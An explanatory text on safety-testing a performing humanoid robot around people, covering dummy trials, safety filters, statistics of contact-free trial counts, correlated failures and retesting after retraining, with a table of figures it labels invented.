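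Testers should run separate trials for moving people, because a robot that steers around a stationary dummy may still plan its path as if a child will stand still. A dummy on a rail can enter the space at different speeds, from different sides and at different moments, including when the robot has one foot in the air. Dummies should come in adult and child sizes, since a camera in the robot's head may not see a small child close to its legs. Volunteers should take part only after the robot has passed the trials with dummies, and they should stay out of its reach.

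The testers should also press the emergency stop at random moments and record where the robot ends up. To test the filter, they can replace the policy with one built to reach for the dummy. A safe policy would rarely trigger the filter, so a fault in the filter could go unnoticed.

Testers should count falls, missed tasks and contacts separately. The following figures are invented and cover 200 trials in which a dummy blocks the motion. One trial can count in several rows.

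| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the routine | 188 | 70 |
| Missed the task | 12 | 130 |
| Fell | 2 | 4 |
| Touched the dummy | 61 | 1 |

Robot A succeeds in 94 per cent of trials but hits the dummy in almost a third of them. Robot B usually stops its routine, which lowers its task score but avoids hitting the dummy. Its falls are concerning because stopping abruptly may have caused them. For each contact, the testers should also record the force and which part of the dummy the robot hit. When contacts are rare, near misses add information, measured by the smallest distance between the robot and the dummy. The testers should count every operator intervention as a failure of the automatic protection.

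### How many clean trials are enough

If the true rate of contacts is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives roughly p = 3/n. After a hundred trials without a contact, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, a robot that gives 20 shows a day could make more than 200 contacts a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a contact. At five minutes each, these trials would take one robot 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days. If one contact occurs, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total.

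These numbers assume that every trial is a fresh draw from the situations the robot will meet. Ten trials in one room, with the same furniture and light, tell the testers less than ten trials in ten rooms. With m trials per room and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a robot is tested 100 times, ten times in each of ten rooms, and results within a room have a correlation of 0.5, the tests are equivalent to about 18 independent trials. A robot that makes no contact with a person in any of them could still have a true contact rate as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

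A simulator can run 30,000 trials in a few hours, but they measure the contact rate only in simulation. If the simulated camera never misses a person behind glass, the trials won't reveal failures that happen when a real camera does. Simulated trials are most useful for finding dangerous cases, which testers can then repeat on the real robot.

Testers can also concentrate on rare events. Suppose a child runs onto the stage in 1 of every 1,000 shows. If the robot avoids the dummy in 300 independent trials of that event, it makes contact in less than about 1 per cent of such events, which adds less than about 1 contact per 100,000 shows to the total. This takes far fewer trials than testing whole shows at random, but it requires a reliable figure for how often children run onto stages, and it leaves out any event that nobody thought to test.

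The failure rates of the policy and the filter can be multiplied only if the filter's rate is measured in cases where the policy goes wrong. If the policy reaches towards a person in 1 of 100 shows and the filter misses 1 in 100 of those movements, both fail in 1 of 10,000 shows. But if they depend on the same camera, both fail when the camera misses a person, and the combined rate could be close to 1 in 100. Giving the filter a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner covering the edge of the stage, makes such shared failures less likely.

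A clean test record also applies only to the version of the robot that was tested. Retraining changes the network's weights, and a new dance moves the limbs through different space, so the contact trials with the policy have to start again. Safety measures that don't depend on the policy, such as the barrier around the stage or a torque limit in the motor controller, can keep their test results if the new motion stays within the conditions of the old tests.
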